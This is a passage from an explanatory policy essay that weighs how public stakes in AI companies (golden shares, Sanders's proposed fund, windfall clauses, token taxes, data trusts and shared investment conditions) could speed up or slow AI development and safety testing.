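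Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may be a better model for a government than ordinary share ownership. The trust's Class T share has votes but no right to profits, and its trustees are not allowed to own Anthropic stock directly, so they can support a costly delay without losing money on shares. A government can get similar power from a golden share, which typically lets it veto certain decisions without owning much of the company.

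Governments already use golden shares for other purposes. The Trump administration took one in US Steel in 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company, mainly to keep production in the United States. In 2021 Chinese state bodies bought 1% of a subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained a seat on the subsidiary's board. No government is publicly known to have taken a golden share to make an AI company test its models. The Chinese example also suggests a danger, because a state can use a veto meant for safety to control what people read.

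Private safeguards have a different weakness, since investors may be able to remove them. In June 2026, before Anthropic published its share structure, Fortune (2026) reported that a large enough majority of the company's investors could abolish the trust. The Class T share has no expiry date, but that offers limited protection if people with enough votes can change the rules that govern it.

### Spending the money or keeping the votes

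Cameron argues that Sanders's fund could not both keep its influence and pay citizens $1,000 a year. Technology companies usually reinvest their profits and pay small dividends, so a shareholder who wants cash has to sell shares and lose the votes attached to them.

A payout of 5% on a $7 trillion fund comes to $350 billion a year. Cameron says this is about ten times the rate technology companies usually pay in dividends. At a dividend rate of 0.5%, the fund would receive $35 billion a year, or about $100 per American. If it sold shares to cover the difference, its stake in each company would fall from 50% to about 32% in ten years. Under the bill, payments must not require the fund to sell shares, so either the payments would have to be much smaller or the companies would have to pay much larger dividends.

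Larger dividends would leave the companies less money for chips. Cameron regards this as a flaw because it would hold back the growth the fund is supposed to share. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast might welcome it. But a company that owes its owners a large cash payment every year also has a reason to release products before they are ready. It is hard to say which effect would be stronger, and it would probably differ between a company that already makes a profit and one that still depends on new investors.

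### A fund as protection for the companies

Zuckerman suspects that a public fund may simply protect AI companies from regulation and competition. He suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance, partly because they have struggled to make a profit. American Action Forum, which opposes Sanders's bill for free-market reasons, similarly expects companies to use the government's directors to lobby for rules that keep out new competitors, or to get better access to public contracts.

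The calculation above suggests that a small stake would give OpenAI little protection through its effect on the budget alone. With 5% of the shares, the government would lose $12.5 billion from the safety rule instead of $10.5 billion. If a gift of that size did protect OpenAI, the reason would more likely be political, because a president who had announced a partnership with the company on behalf of the American people would be reluctant to tell them that its product is dangerous.

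The closest precedent so far is Intel. When the government took a stake in the company, Intel became less accountable for building its factories, though this had nothing to do with safety. But Cameron notes that the government has recently examined some AI companies more closely, even as Trump has talked about the government owning part of them.

Sanders's bill includes some protection against this kind of favouritism. Commissioners could not own shares in AI companies, have worked for one in the previous two years, or take a job with one for five years after leaving. They would have to publish their votes at least every three months. They could not use the fund to rescue a failing AI company, although Congress could pay for a rescue with other money.

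But the bill does not set up a separate safety regulator. The same commission would have to protect the public and keep the fund financially sound, a dual role similar to that of the Minerals Management Service. Cameron asks why a government that wants to regulate AI companies should buy or seize shares in them first. One answer is that a director can object to a plan before the public or a regulator hears of it. A law has the advantage of covering every developer, including those in which the government owns no shares.

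### Cash, compute or data instead of shares

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute set out the windfall clause in a 2020 report. A company that signed it would owe nothing until its profits became extraordinary, for example more than 1% of the world's economic output, which is over $1 trillion a year and far more than any company has earned. Signing now should cost little, since most companies that sign will never have to pay.

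The clause could reduce haste by making winning less important. In the earlier race model, a credible promise to share the profits could lead two bitter rivals to take full precautions if it halved their enmity. The promise would do much less to slow competitors who mainly fear each other's power, and the United States and China are not racing just for money.

Companies can also back out of such promises. OpenAI used to cap its investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the first round, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit that controlled it. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and the company has put about 5% of its stock into its own Public Benefit Fund. These commitments don't depend on a huge windfall, but they don't require the company to share its profits with rivals or the public.

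A tax on AI use would raise money without giving the government shares in AI companies. Under the token tax that Irwin and colleagues propose, an AI company would pay a percentage of what it charges for a model's output, and cloud providers would check the amounts. At their example rate of 10%, a government would lose $1 billion in revenue if a safety rule prevented $10 billion in taxable sales. The government would still have a reason to want more AI use, but its revenue would not depend on what investors expect the companies to earn decades from now.

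Frazier suggests that each government put a fixed share of its military AI budget, such as 5%, into endowed institutions that develop AI for health care, education and the climate. At 5%, a country with a $10 billion military AI budget would contribute $500 million a year. Technology companies and philanthropists would also give money, and the companies would add computing time. The institutions' managers would be independent in the way that central banks are.

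Frazier presents this as a plan for countries that are unwilling to slow down, so it would probably change what they build more than how fast they build it. The managers would not profit from AI companies, which removes one reason for them to oppose safety rules. But their income would rise with military spending on AI, so they might be reluctant to criticise an arms race. Gifts of compute also make a poor endowment, because an institution given only chips would soon need new ones, perhaps from the companies whose models it was supposed to examine.

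The United States already has a similar but smaller programme, the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics access to computing power and other AI tools. Frazier supports a bill to make it permanent. A programme like this could require safety tests for the projects it supports.

From 2018, several National Health Service hospital trusts in Britain let Sensyne Health, a company that used AI for medical research, analyse anonymised patient data in return for shares and royalties. Sensyne almost ran out of money in early 2022, and its shares had lost nearly all their value by the time it left the stock market. While the arrangement lasted, the hospitals stood to gain from the commercial success of a company whose use of their data they were supposed to monitor.

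UK Biobank, a charity, holds genetic and health data from half a million volunteers. Universities and companies can apply to use the data for health research in the public interest, for a fee that helps cover costs. The charity doesn't need any particular applicant to succeed, so it can turn applicants down. It has also moved researchers towards analysing the data on its online platform instead of downloading copies, which gives it more control over how they use the data. A national data fund that wanted to avoid rushing AI development would do better to follow this model than to ask for shares in the companies that use its data.

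### Which designs would reduce haste

A public fund is most likely to speed up AI if it owns only AI companies and citizens expect payments that rise with those companies' share prices. Several changes could reduce the pressure to speed up, and governments have tried most of them in other industries.

| | Likely effect on haste | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| Savings spread across the economy | Less reason to favour AI companies, but little power over them | Yes, in Norway |
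| A safety regulator separate from the owner | Less haste, if the regulator has skilled staff | Yes, in oil, but not alongside an AI fund |
| Safety conditions on money or compute | A delay until the developer has met them | No state fund is publicly known to have done so |
| A veto without a claim on profits | A delay if the government uses it for safety | Yes, for steel and media |
| Published contracts | Small, but outsiders can spot deadlines and exemptions | Yes, in oil and mining |
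| Payments that don't follow AI share prices | Voters lose less when a safety rule takes effect | Partly: Alaska and Norway smooth theirs |

Some of these measures would be fairly easy to adopt. More than fifty countries belong to the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, which since 2021 has required its members to publish new oil, gas and mining contracts. A government could also publish its contracts with AI companies when it gives them public data or buys their shares. Parts of the contracts might have to stay secret for security reasons, but the schedule and any exemption from testing usually would not.

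Independence from ministers is harder to arrange. A 2025 US House bill would have set up a 25-member commission to spend two years studying a national wealth fund. To keep the commission independent, the bill's sponsors placed it within the Federal Reserve System, the central bank, and required it to consult the Santiago Principles, according to the Office of Rep. McGarvey (2025). This would have been a more careful start than a deal between a president and a chief executive, but the bill concerned wealth funds in general and did not address AI safety.

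A public fund could slow AI development most directly by attaching safety conditions to its investment. For instance, it could hold back part of the money until outside testers had examined a model. This would work only if the developer needed that fund's money. If Abu Dhabi's fund required six months of testing and Qatar's did not, the developer would probably turn to Qatar's.

Funds could avoid undercutting each other by agreeing on common conditions. Private banks did something similar in 2003, when ten of them adopted the Equator Principles, a set of environmental and social standards for lending to large projects such as dams and pipelines. More than a hundred financial institutions have since joined. Critics say the banks still finance damaging projects, so signing up would not be enough. An AI version would need testers who could refuse to approve a model, and funds willing to withhold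 money from models the testers rejected.
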